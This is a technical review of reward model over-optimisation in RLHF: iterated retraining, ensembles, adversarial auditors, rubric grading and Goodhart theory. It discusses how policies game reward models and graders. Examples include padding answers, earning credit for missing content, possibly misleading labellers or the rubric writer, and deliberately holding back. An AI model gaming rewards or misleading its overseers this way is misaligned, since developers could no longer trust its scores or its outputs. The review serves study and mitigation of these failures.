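*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tests whether iteration prevents over-optimisation or only postpones it. As in the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, a gold reward model replaced human labellers. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million, and the proxy reward models 70 million or 160 million. In each round, the gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for every setting except one, which had four.

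The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed over the rounds, and the policy reached higher gold scores for the same KL divergence from the starting model. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every design. The clearest difference was at high KL divergence. Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy's gold score collapsed and became negative. Fourth-round policies that had restarted from the original model stayed positive there. (The zero point of such scores is arbitrary, so the collapse matters more than the sign.)

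The averages don't show all of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because a few very high scores can strongly affect training. At high KL divergence, the two distributions moved apart again in every round, most rapidly in the first.

They varied three parts of the procedure:

| Design choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | all rounds pooled, the newest round only, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | pooling did best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
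| Which reward models to use | the newest, the average score of all of them, the lowest score, or one model with averaged weights | little difference with small reward models; average and lowest scores improved substantially with larger ones |
| Where the policy starts each round | the original model, the previous round's policy, or a blend of the previous round's starting and final weights | the original model was most reliable |

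Pooling changes both the source and the amount of data. By the fourth round, a pooled reward model has about 4,000 comparisons, compared with 1,000 in the first. Wolf and colleagues attribute the advantage of pooling to the larger amount of data.

The runs that used only the newest comparisons are better evidence about the effect of iteration, because their reward model started from the same base network every round and trained on no more comparisons than in the first round. Yet these runs also avoided the first round's collapse at high KL divergence. A larger dataset can't explain that, so it seems to matter that the comparisons came from an already optimised policy. However, this was the setting with only four seeds.

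Each round also added new gold labels. Wolf and colleagues did not test updating the reward model without them, so their results support adaptation only when it uses new outside information. The gold model was also correct by definition, so the policy could not learn to fool the labeller. Human labellers can be fooled, and if a policy learned to mislead them, one of the conditions for bounding the damage would no longer hold.

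### A better reward does not always repair the policy

Continuing from the latest policy keeps the previous round's training, which restarting from the original model throws away. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, although the reward model kept receiving new labels.

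They attribute this to falling entropy. After long training, the policy's answers to a prompt are nearly alike, so even an accurate reward model has few differences to reward. Jin and colleagues saw a similar problem when they switched from self-certainty to real test cases late in training. The toy audit of tricks A and B left this problem out, because its policy could switch to honest behaviour as soon as the scores changed.

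Starting a round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights steadily improved average gold scores, particularly with the larger reward model, but runs that had over-optimised badly did not recover. Developers who want to keep a policy's progress between rounds therefore need to stop each round before the policy over-optimises badly, which requires a measure other than the proxy score.

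### Could old exploits come back?

Old comparisons are plausibly worth keeping even when new ones are available. Suppose the first reward model overrates long answers. The policy pads its answers, the gold model gives them lower scores, and the second reward model learns to penalise padding. The policy then writes short answers, so the third round contains almost no comparisons between padded and concise ones. A reward model trained only on that round has little evidence against padding and may start to favour it again.

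This is an inference, since Wolf and colleagues did not track individual exploits between rounds. Their fixed-size sample of old and new comparisons did only slightly better than the newest data alone. If old exploits had returned often, the difference would probably have been larger. Restarting the policy from the original model doesn't prevent old exploits from returning, because the policy can discover them again.

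*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) provides stronger evidence that old data can matter. In a simulation, a policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space where the true reward peaked at one target. In every round, a small neural network learned from the exact true rewards of five new points and some recent ones. The policy first approached the target but then drifted away, and it was still far from it after 4,000 rounds.

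Increasing the number of stored points from 1 to 500 did not reliably prevent this. Keeping every point did allow the policy to approach the target, as did using a larger reward network, with 256 units per layer instead of 32. So in addition to new, correct labels, the reward model needed either enough past data or the capacity to represent the true reward. As in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, keeping every point also meant training on far more data, up to 20,000 points here, so the benefit may not come specifically from remembering old exploits.

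Gauthier and colleagues attribute the failure to timing. By the time retraining corrects the scores in one region, the policy has moved to another where the reward model is still wrong. Ordinary training doesn't account for how the policy's outputs will affect the next reward model. In their theory, training that did would lead the policy to avoid overrated outputs, because producing them leads to labels that lower their scores.

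The earlier worry that a far-sighted agent would manipulate its own reward doesn't seem to apply here, because the labels are always correct. The policy can influence which outputs get labelled but not which labels they get, so looking ahead gives it a reason to avoid exploits. If it could mislead the labeller, looking ahead could give it a reason to do that instead.

They turned this into a correction to the reward. In its simplest form, the correction adds the change in an output's score between the last two reward models, multiplied by a chosen weight. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score from 5 to 3, its reward falls by a further 2 times that weight. They tested a version for pairwise comparisons on a 1-billion-parameter language model, with a frozen language model in place of human labellers. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, another model judged the corrected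 policy better on 242 and the ordinary one better on 201, with the rest tied.

A version that used the simulated labeller's preferences to compute the correction won 440 to 256. But it used those preferences for all eight candidate answers to each prompt, while ordinary training used them only for the chosen one. Its larger advantage may therefore come partly from the extra outside information. Each method had only one training run.

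### Reusing the same labels

Retraining can also help without new labels. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) retrained the reward model on the original comparisons but gave more weight to those that resembled the current policy's outputs. The weight of a pair is

w = [π(a) × π(b)] / [π₁(a) × π₁(b)],

where a and b are the two answers, π is the current policy and π₁ is the starting one. If the current policy is four times as likely as the starting one to write a, and half as likely to write b, the pair counts twice as much.

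Retraining can help because a small reward model can't fit every kind of answer equally well, so it should concentrate on the kinds the policy now writes. This is consistent with Aouad and colleagues' upper bound on what any method can gain from a fixed set of comparisons, because the first reward model may not have used all the information in them.

On a summarisation task judged by an 8-billion-parameter gold model, the method raised the policy's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds. Reweighting seems to account for only part of this gain. The method also changes the KL penalty to measure the policy's distance from the previous stage's policy instead of the starting one. In a single-seed comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The weights also could not vary much, because Ackermann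 and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 to keep training stable, which shrinks even a millionfold difference to about 1.4%.

Reweighting also cannot help when the policy finds an exploit that was absent from the original answers. If none of the labelled stories contains "galactic", the reward model cannot learn from them how readers judge the word, however the stories are weighted.

### Several reward models at once

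Another way to get more from the same labels is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. The seed determined the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores R₁ to R₅ in three ways:

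- **Mean:** the average of the scores.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets how much disagreement costs.

Suppose four of the five models give a flawed answer a score of 1 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 8, while all five give a good answer 2.

| Answer | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
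| Flawed | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Good | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |

The mean still prefers the flawed answer, while the other two rules prefer the good one.

Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and in some experiments they reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, neither the worst-case nor the uncertainty-weighted rule led to over-optimisation, but averaging the reward models' scores did when labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

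Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. With these rules, a penalty weight of 0.01 was enough and caused no noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which kept the policy so close to its starting point that it missed much of the possible gain.

An ensemble of reward models cannot reveal a mistake that all its members share, such as overrating padded answers because the labelled data favoured them, but new comparisons can correct it. Wolf and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models from different rounds. Ensembles of 70-million-parameter models did no better than the newest reward model alone. Ensembles of 160-million-parameter models had, by the fourth round, come close to the results of pooling all the data.

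### Training the reward model and the policy together

Some recent methods update the reward model throughout training instead of between rounds. *CoRe* (2026) does this for video generation. It attributes reward hacking there to a lack of supervision in the regions that optimisation creates, so it keeps refitting the reward model to the generator's current samples.

These methods differ in what they use to correct the reward model. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the reward model trains on them with self-supervision before scoring them for the next policy update. The method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model feedback from the policy, including the policy's internal activations. This may help the reward model follow changes in the policy, but it also gives the policy another way to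 influence its reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that when an evaluator and a policy adapt to each other without outside grounding, both can settle on the same shortcut. The reward model can then look accurate on the policy's outputs because it shares the policy's mistake.

Adversarial training deliberately targets a reward model's weaknesses. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) used adversarially trained reward models to train policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters. These policies tended to move less far from their starting point per token than policies trained with ordinary reward models, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. The judge's preference is the more important result, because the smaller movement alone could mean that the policies had learned less, but the judge is also a proxy.

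*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate "Hacker" policy to exploit a frozen reward model while an "Auditor" learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. When the real policy trains, the Auditor reduces the reward for answers that look exploitative. An Auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others, which matters because correcting a language model's exploits one at a time is impractical. However, the policy can still optimise against the Auditor's learned score, and the Hacker may have missed kinds of exploit that the policy will find.

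Baldo and colleagues tested a similar fix. They used a language model to identify exploits in the policy's outputs, then retrained their reward model on those exploits. This did not prevent reward hacking. Training a reward model on known exploits seems to leave enough unknown ones for the policy to use.

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) uses existing music to correct the policy. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell chord sequences in a dataset of that music from those the current policy writes. The policy earns an extra reward of −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that a sequence came from the dataset. This reward is about 0.7 when D is 0.5 and 2.3 when D is 0.9. If the policy starts to repeat one rewarded pattern, the discriminator can learn to recognise it, which lowers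 the extra reward.

The dataset gives this loop examples that the policy cannot alter, and nobody has to label new outputs. But the discriminator measures resemblance to existing music, so a good but unusual sequence can lose reward. If the discriminator improves too quickly, it also rejects everything the policy writes, which gives the policy almost no guidance on how to improve.

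## Reward weights and grading rubrics that change during training

Developers can also adapt a reward without retraining any reward model. If the reward combines several scores, they can change how much each one counts. If a language model grades answers against a written rubric, they can change the criteria.

### Stopping each reward at its useful level

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) adapt the weights in a reward that combines several scores. They define a score's *proxy point* as the value beyond which raising the score makes the true evaluation worse. Fixed weights keep rewarding increases in a score after it passes this point.

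The researchers trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched the line a person had written. The other, intent, was 1 if a classifier gave both lines the same purpose, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise. When they trained on either reward alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell. Because the rewards are correlated, the best pair of reward values differed from the values at which the score peaked for each reward alone. The constrained runs used proxy points of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

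Their most successful version solves this problem:

maximise −KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to v₁(π) = θ₁ and v₂(π) = θ₂,

where π₀ is the starting policy, vᵢ is the policy's average score on reward i, and θᵢ is that reward's proxy point. The policy has to reach both levels while changing as little as possible. To enforce this, each reward gets an adjustable weight μᵢ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, and the policy maximises −KL + μ₁v₁ + μ₂v₂. Training also keeps updating the weights:

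μᵢ ← μᵢ + η(θᵢ − vᵢ),

where η is a step size.

Suppose both weights start at 0.5, η is 10, and the policy scores 0.20 on METEOR and 0.50 on intent. METEOR is 0.03 below its level, so its weight rises to 0.8. Intent is 0.02 above its level, so its weight falls to 0.3. Leaving the KL term aside, a change that raises intent by 0.02 and lowers METEOR by 0.01 would have increased the weighted score by 0.005 under the old weights, but decreases it by 0.002 under the new ones. If intent stayed at 0.50 for two more updates, its weight would reach −0.1, and training would start pushing intent down.

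Over five seeds, this version and a similar one scored higher on the evaluation than ordinary fixed-weight training given the same number of tuning runs. Lowering the thresholds by 10% made the evaluation score level off too early, and raising them by 10% led to over-optimisation. The constrained method also held up better when training ran three times as long.

The weight updates steer each score towards a number taken from an outside evaluation, and contain no information about quality themselves. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every method they tried needs some access to the true objective. Their evaluation averaged six automatic measures of word overlap and variety. They chose it because both rewards could be over-optimised against it, not because it tracked human preferences. The experiment therefore shows that the method can stop at a known level, but not that it produced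 better conversation.

They also tried finding the thresholds within a single run. Each time the policy reached a pair of thresholds, or ran out of time, they checked the evaluation score, and a search algorithm proposed the next pair. This needed much less training in total. It also meant that the system was optimising the evaluation score, although a search over two numbers puts far less optimisation pressure on the score than training a whole policy on it would.

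*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the method to a single reward model based on a language model, but finding the proxy point still required an outside evaluation, in this case by a gold model. The method would be harder to apply to rubrics, because one prompt can have dozens of criteria, each with its own proxy point.

### How policies exploit a fixed rubric

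In rubric-based training, a language model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The policy can exploit the grader's mistakes or the gaps in the rubric.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with fixed rubrics, using either a weak or a strong grader. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models graded the answers too. Among the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit, the researchers measured what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

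| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A better grader prevented most, but not all, of the exploitation. Both graders credited answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, inferred claims that the answers never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the required one. CHERRL, a 2026 study summarised in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026), gives more direct evidence that such mistakes cause the exploitation, because the policy exploited known biases planted in its grader.

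*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) measured how often graders give credit for missing content. A stronger model edited 1,000 answers that had received credit during training, deleting everything that met the relevant criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 70%. When the deletions removed only generic statements, the figures were 93% and 95%. A policy trained with these graders could therefore leave out most of the substance and lose little reward.

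Training on a rubric with gaps can make answers worse even when the grading is accurate. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including particular content, and only about 9% depended on checking for errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues note that the link between this weighting and the change in answers is a correlation, and they ran each configuration once.

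*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes another gap, which comes from adding up the criteria. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for telling a patient to call an ambulance and 2 points for each of five easy items, such as a clear layout. An answer that has all the easy items but doesn't mention an ambulance scores 10 out of 15, while one that only says to call an ambulance scores 5.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They sampled answers with the rubric in the policy's instructions, then measured how much less probability the policy assigned to those answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak grader's score kept rising after that peak. Like a confidence reward, the gap is computed from the policy's probabilities, but nobody trained the policy to reduce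 it, which may be why it stayed informative.

### DR Tulu's evolving rubrics

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations. It is hard to anticipate everything such a report could get right or wrong, so they had GPT-4.1 write new criteria throughout training. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini did the grading. For most questions, the procedure was:

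1. Before training, a web search on the question retrieves documents. The writer uses them to produce a first set of criteria, which stay in use throughout.
2. At each training step, the policy writes several reports. The writer receives the question, the reports, the search results behind them and the existing criteria.
3. The writer adds criteria for strengths or facts that the rubric misses, and for recurring faults, such as copying sources word for word to raise the citation score.
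4. The grader scores the reports, and the policy trains on the scores.
5. The system drops any added criterion on which all the reports scored the same. If too many remain, it keeps those whose scores vary most.

Shao and colleagues call this reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics (RLER). Tan and colleagues use the same acronym for reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards, which pools several models' votes and doesn't involve rubrics.

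The last step removes any criterion that every report meets or every report exploits, because all the reports then get the same score. Criteria that only some reports exploit are harder to remove. If a share p of the reports gets credit for a yes-or-no criterion, the standard deviation of its scores is √(p(1 − p)). This is the square root of the learnability score and has a similar weakness, since a criterion that the grader wrongly credits in half the reports ranks as high as one that half the reports really meet. The system also drops a criterion against a fault once no report has the fault, so the writer would have to notice the fault again if it came back.

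In a small experiment, the procedure corrected an unexpected fault. The policy trained on a single request, to write a survey of a technique for combining language models with search. The initial rubric only required the survey to mention the first paper on the technique. Some answers contained irrelevant Python code. The rubric writer added a criterion against it, and such answers became rarer than in a run with a fixed rubric. But few real rubrics start with only one criterion.

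In the main comparison, using only the first set of criteria, without the evolving ones, lowered the average on three benchmarks by a modest 2 points at most, and the gap widened as training went on. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so most of the improvement probably didn't depend on the rubrics evolving.

Some of it came from the documents. Shao and colleagues compared three kinds of fixed rubric after 500 steps of training:

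| Fixed rubric | Average on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 54.7 |
| One general rubric for every question | 54.8 |
| Separate rubrics, written without a search | 55.6 |
| Separate rubrics, written from search results | 56.7 |

Without a search, only 22% of the criteria stated a specific fact that the report should contain. With one, 56% did.

The rubric writer did not have to be a strong model. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, both wrote the rubrics and graded the answers, the average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 for the GPT models. This makes it less likely that the gains came from imitating a stronger judge, although the policy had already learned from GPT-5's reports before this stage.

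None of these comparisons measured exploitation directly, but Shao and colleagues found that the models with the highest training reward did not always score best on the benchmarks. They suspect a mismatch between training and the benchmarks, including preferences specific to the training grader.

### Dropping, reweighting and rewording criteria

Yang and colleagues tested two simpler ways of changing a rubric. Their own method randomly drops some of the criteria at each step, while POW3R gives more weight to criteria on which the policy's attempts differ. The table shows the average score that the stronger judge gave the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions late in training.

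| Rubric during training | Stronger judge's score | Credited criteria that the stronger judge rejected (% of all criteria) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| About half the criteria dropped at random | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| More weight on criteria that divide the attempts | 27.0% | 42.2% |

On science questions, random dropping raised the score from 50.4% to 57.4%. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points for the unchanged rubric. These are single runs, so the medical differences could be partly due to chance.

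Randomly dropping criteria adds no information about what makes an answer good, and the policy cannot influence which criteria are dropped. It may work by making each trick raise the reward less reliably. POW3R, by contrast, responds to the policy, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it concentrates training on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit. DR Tulu uses the same signal as POW3R to choose which criteria to keep, but it also continually adds new ones and never drops the initial set.

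Fan and Yoon let the policy's mistakes change the rubric within limits. Between stages of training, their system adds weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails, but never enough for an optional criterion to outweigh an essential one. A language model also rewords unclear criteria after reading recent answers. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The system accepts a rewording only if it brings grades on separate answers closer to a reference panel's and a second review confirms that the requirement has not changed. The grader must also check separately that the answer contains the required content.

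Freezing both the rubric's wording and its weights lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score by 3.2 points on a hard medical benchmark, and a related model's score by 4.4 points on questions about dental X-rays. However, a new copy of the model trained on the finished rubric from the start scored only 9.0% on the medical benchmark, compared with 13.0% for the full method and 10.6% for ordinary training with an unchanged rubric. Fan and Yoon think the full method helps because it matches the rubric to the model's errors at each stage. Each configuration used only one seed, so chance could also explain part of the difference.

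### When the rubric writer becomes the target

The relocation argument applies well to evolving rubrics. The criteria are the parameters of the reward, the writer's procedure is the update rule, and the policy's answers are part of the data. A policy could therefore earn reward from the writer's errors as well as the grader's. If the writer misses a fault in the policy's reports, no criterion will penalise it. If the writer mistakes a bad habit, such as ending every section with a confident summary, for a strength, it may add a criterion that rewards the habit. Fan and Yoon warn that revising a rubric from the policy's answers can make the rubric drift towards what the policy already does.

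Retrieved documents may limit the drift in evolving rubrics. Suppose a report says that a drug trial had 400 patients when it had 40. A rubric writer that is given only the policy's reports might turn the wrong number into a criterion, but one that also has the published trial can require the right number, and the policy cannot edit the publication. However, the policy chooses its own searches during training, so it affects which documents reach the writer. DR Tulu's first search avoids this because it uses only the original question. Documents also help much less with judgements about length, relevance or clarity than with facts, and relevance and conciseness were among the qualities that declined under fixed rubrics.

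Human review could cover some of those judgements, because people can read and reject a criterion, unlike the weights of a reward model. But there may be too many criteria to review in full. DR Tulu trained on about 9,000 questions, and its instructions allow up to five new criteria each time a question comes up, so a single pass could produce about 45,000. Reviewers could check a sample, or only the criteria that apply to many questions. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs rubrics before training, when the policy has had no chance to influence them, but these repairs cannot address exploits that appear later.

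It is still unclear how much these safeguards help, because the published comparisons for DR Tulu report benchmark scores, not how often the policy earns undeserved credit. Comparing a fixed reward with an adaptive one, as suggested earlier, would test this more directly if a separate panel judged both models with and without the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues list updating rubrics during training as a natural next step for their own experiments.

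## Which kinds of Goodhart failure adaptation reduces

Retraining a reward model on new labels reduced over-optimisation in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, while recomputing a majority vote made training collapse. Both rewards adapt to the policy, so adaptation alone is little evidence that a reward is safe. It helps more to ask which of the four kinds of Goodhart failure the adaptation reduces. Manheim and Garrabrant say the four kinds often occur together, and few of the experiments tried to separate them, so many of the entries below are inferences.

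| Case | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty bonuses | helps: single surprises fade with repeated visits | worse: the bonus fades except where outcomes are random | no help: new sights need not bring points | not tested |
| Learning progress and regret | helps if new attempts replace old readings | mixed: tasks follow ability, but tasks with random outcomes pile up | no help: a coin flip can look learnable | possible: a learner could gain by holding back |
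| Majority votes | partly: more votes remove chance but not shared mistakes | worse: labels follow the policy into collapse | no help: training raises agreement itself | not tested |
| Confidence | no help: the same model scores again | mixed: a moving scorer avoided one exploit in some runs | no help: training raises confidence itself | not tested |
| Self-written problems | no help without outside answers | mixed: difficulty keeps up, but labels get worse | no help: ambiguity also splits answers | some signs: a question-writer padded its questions |
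| Retrained reward models | helps with new labels | helps, but lags behind the policy | helps if the labelled answers differ in the right way | not tested: the gold model's labels were always correct |
| Changing weights and rubrics | little help: the same grader marks the answers | helps if an outside evaluation sets the limits | partly: a new criterion can penalise an exploit | possible: the policy can influence the rubric writer |

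Retrained reward models are the only case with an improvement in three columns, and those improvements depend mostly on new outside labels.

### New measurements and repeated ones

Suppose a proxy score is the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, with variances V and E. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy score then brings V/(V + E) points of true value on average, so reducing the noise increases the true value gained per point.

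Averaging several scores removes only the noise that differs between them. Suppose each of n scores has an error variance of 1, and a share s of that variance comes from mistakes that all the scores have in common. The average then has an error variance of

s + (1 − s)/n.

If V is also 1, half of the apparent gain from a single score is real. Averaging 16 scores changes this as follows:

- **Independent errors (s = 0):** the error variance falls to 0.06, and 94% of the gain is real.
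- **Half-shared errors (s = 0.5):** it falls to 0.53, and 65% of the gain is real.
- **Fully shared errors (s = 1):** it stays at 1, and 50% of the gain is real.

With half-shared errors, even a million scores would not make more than 67% of the gain real.

When one model scores the same answer 16 times, the errors are almost fully shared. If the model samples its grades at random, averaging removes that randomness, but a misconception affects every grade in the same way. Similarly, drawing more attempts for a majority vote removes random variation but not a misconception that affects every attempt.

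Gao and colleagues found that new data also matters when training the reward model. A single pass over four times as many comparisons substantially raised the gold score that optimisation reached, whereas four passes over the original set gave the same score as one.

New measurements can reduce regressional failure but never remove it. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable, because any inexact measure diverges from the goal where the measure is highest.

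### Retraining where the policy now is

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two sources of extremal failure. A proxy may be a simplification that fits only the region where people collected the data, or the relationship between proxy and goal may itself change beyond some boundary. New data from the region the policy has reached can help with both.

For example, suppose an answer of x hundred words has a true value of 4x − x², which peaks at 4 when the answer is 200 words long. The reward model can only fit a straight line, and its first data comes from very short answers, where the slope is 4, so it rewards every extra word equally. If nobody retrains it, the policy keeps making its answers longer, and beyond 400 words their true value is negative.

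Now suppose the developers refit the line at the policy's current length after every 150-word change. The slope is 4 at the start, 1 at 150 words and −2 at 300 words, so the policy goes up to 300 words and then back to 150. It keeps alternating between 150-word answers worth 3.75 and 300-word answers worth 3. If the developers refitted the line after every 100-word change instead, the policy would stop at 200 words.

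Retraining therefore limits the damage, but the reward model is accurate for the policy's behavior at the last update, and that behavior has since changed, as it did in Gauthier and colleagues' simulation.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to predict the benefit of retraining. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward is

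R = d(a − b log d + b log k).

With a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 20, one round gives a gold reward of 5.0, two give 8.5 and four give about 12. Doubling the number of rounds always adds the same amount, so each additional round adds less than the one before. The formula fails for large k. In this example, it predicts a gold reward above a × d for more than 20 rounds, which would mean that over-optimisation was beneficial.

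Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. It assumes that distances add up across rounds and that a and b stay constant. Retraining leaves regressional failure untouched in their model because a is assumed not to change. If developers pool the comparisons from every round, the reward model learns from more data, and regressional failure could shrink too. Wolf and colleagues saw most methods level off after the third round, which roughly fits the formula, but their policies did not divide a fixed distance between the rounds.

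### When very large errors are common enough to matter

Developers often try to limit extremal failure with a KL penalty. Whether this works depends partly on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when the error in the proxy reward is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed. In that case, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL divergence from the starting model close to zero, but their true value is no better than the starting model's.

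Suppose, for example, that the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy can produce outputs with errors above t with probability 10/t instead, changing nothing else. Errors above t average 1.5t, so this raises the average reward by about 15 for any large t. With t = 1,000, the policy exploits the reward model in 1% of its outputs, and its KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it does so in one output in 100,000, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. The gain stays the same while the penalty almost disappears, so a larger penalty weight does not help. If the reward were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.15 nats could raise its average by at most 0.55.

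They also proved that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value of the best policy grows without limit as the developers relax the penalty.

The negative result shows that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both reward and KL divergence. They worry more about training that adjusts the penalty to hold the divergence at a fixed target. A policy trained this way can still raise its reward by making rare exploits more extreme, and it may give up quality elsewhere to do so.

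To check how heavy the tails are in practice, they tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, but the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model overrated. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.03 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original policy. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so this doesn't rule out heavy tails.

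If reward models are light-tailed, the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues saw needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true value. In their example, the true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one standard deviation of the average get a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get an exact score. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value. But nearly all the highest scores come from ordinary answers with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores never finds the excellent answers.

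### Strong, weak and benign forms

In another theoretical paper, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the correlation between proxy and goal among options selected for having the highest proxy scores. They call it *weak* Goodhart when this correlation is close to zero, so further selection is useless, and *strong* Goodhart when it is negative, so further selection is harmful.

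They mostly assume that the error is independent of the goal, and they find that the outcome depends on the tails:

- **Normal goal and error:** the correlation approaches zero, but extremely slowly.
- **Bounded goal, exponential error:** the goal rises and then stays level.
- **Bounded goal, power-law error:** the goal rises and then falls, eventually back to its average without any selection.
- **Power laws for both:** the proxy stays excellent if the error has the thinner tail, and becomes harmful if the error has the thicker one.

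When the goal is bounded and the proxy's errors follow a power law, the paper estimates that selection starts to do harm when it is narrower than roughly the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of options, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal over all options. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. This estimate doesn't apply in every case. In one of the paper's examples, where the goal and the errors both follow power laws, the same kind of rule would put the limit at about one in 256, but harm began only at around one in four million.

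A follow-up paper, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), drops the independence assumption and bases its definitions on the goal. Goodhart's law is *benign* if the proxy stops being informative but the goal still reaches its maximum. It is *weak* if the goal stays below its maximum, and *strong* if the goal falls to its minimum. This definition of "strong" is stricter than the earlier paper's, which required only a negative correlation.

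They find that normal distributions give the benign form even when the goal and the error are correlated, provided that the goal varies more than the error. If a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, the average goal among options scoring above a high threshold m is about

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, the goal averages 0.67m. The condition on the variances matters because with a still 1, but b = 4 and c = −1.5, the goal averages −0.25m. Selecting for higher scores then lowers the goal on average, even without heavy tails.

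Their heavy-tailed example gives the strong form because the error tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. The goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly show that selection can drive the goal down without limit even when the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. This happens if the error's tail is thickest for the worst outcomes. The harm therefore depends on which outputs the reward model overrates, as well as how badly it overrates them.

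### What a changing reward does to the theorems

All these results concern a fixed reward and a fixed starting distribution of outputs, and most describe what happens as optimisation increases without limit. An adaptive objective changes the reward's errors at every update, so a reward that meets the conditions for these results at the start of training may not meet them later.

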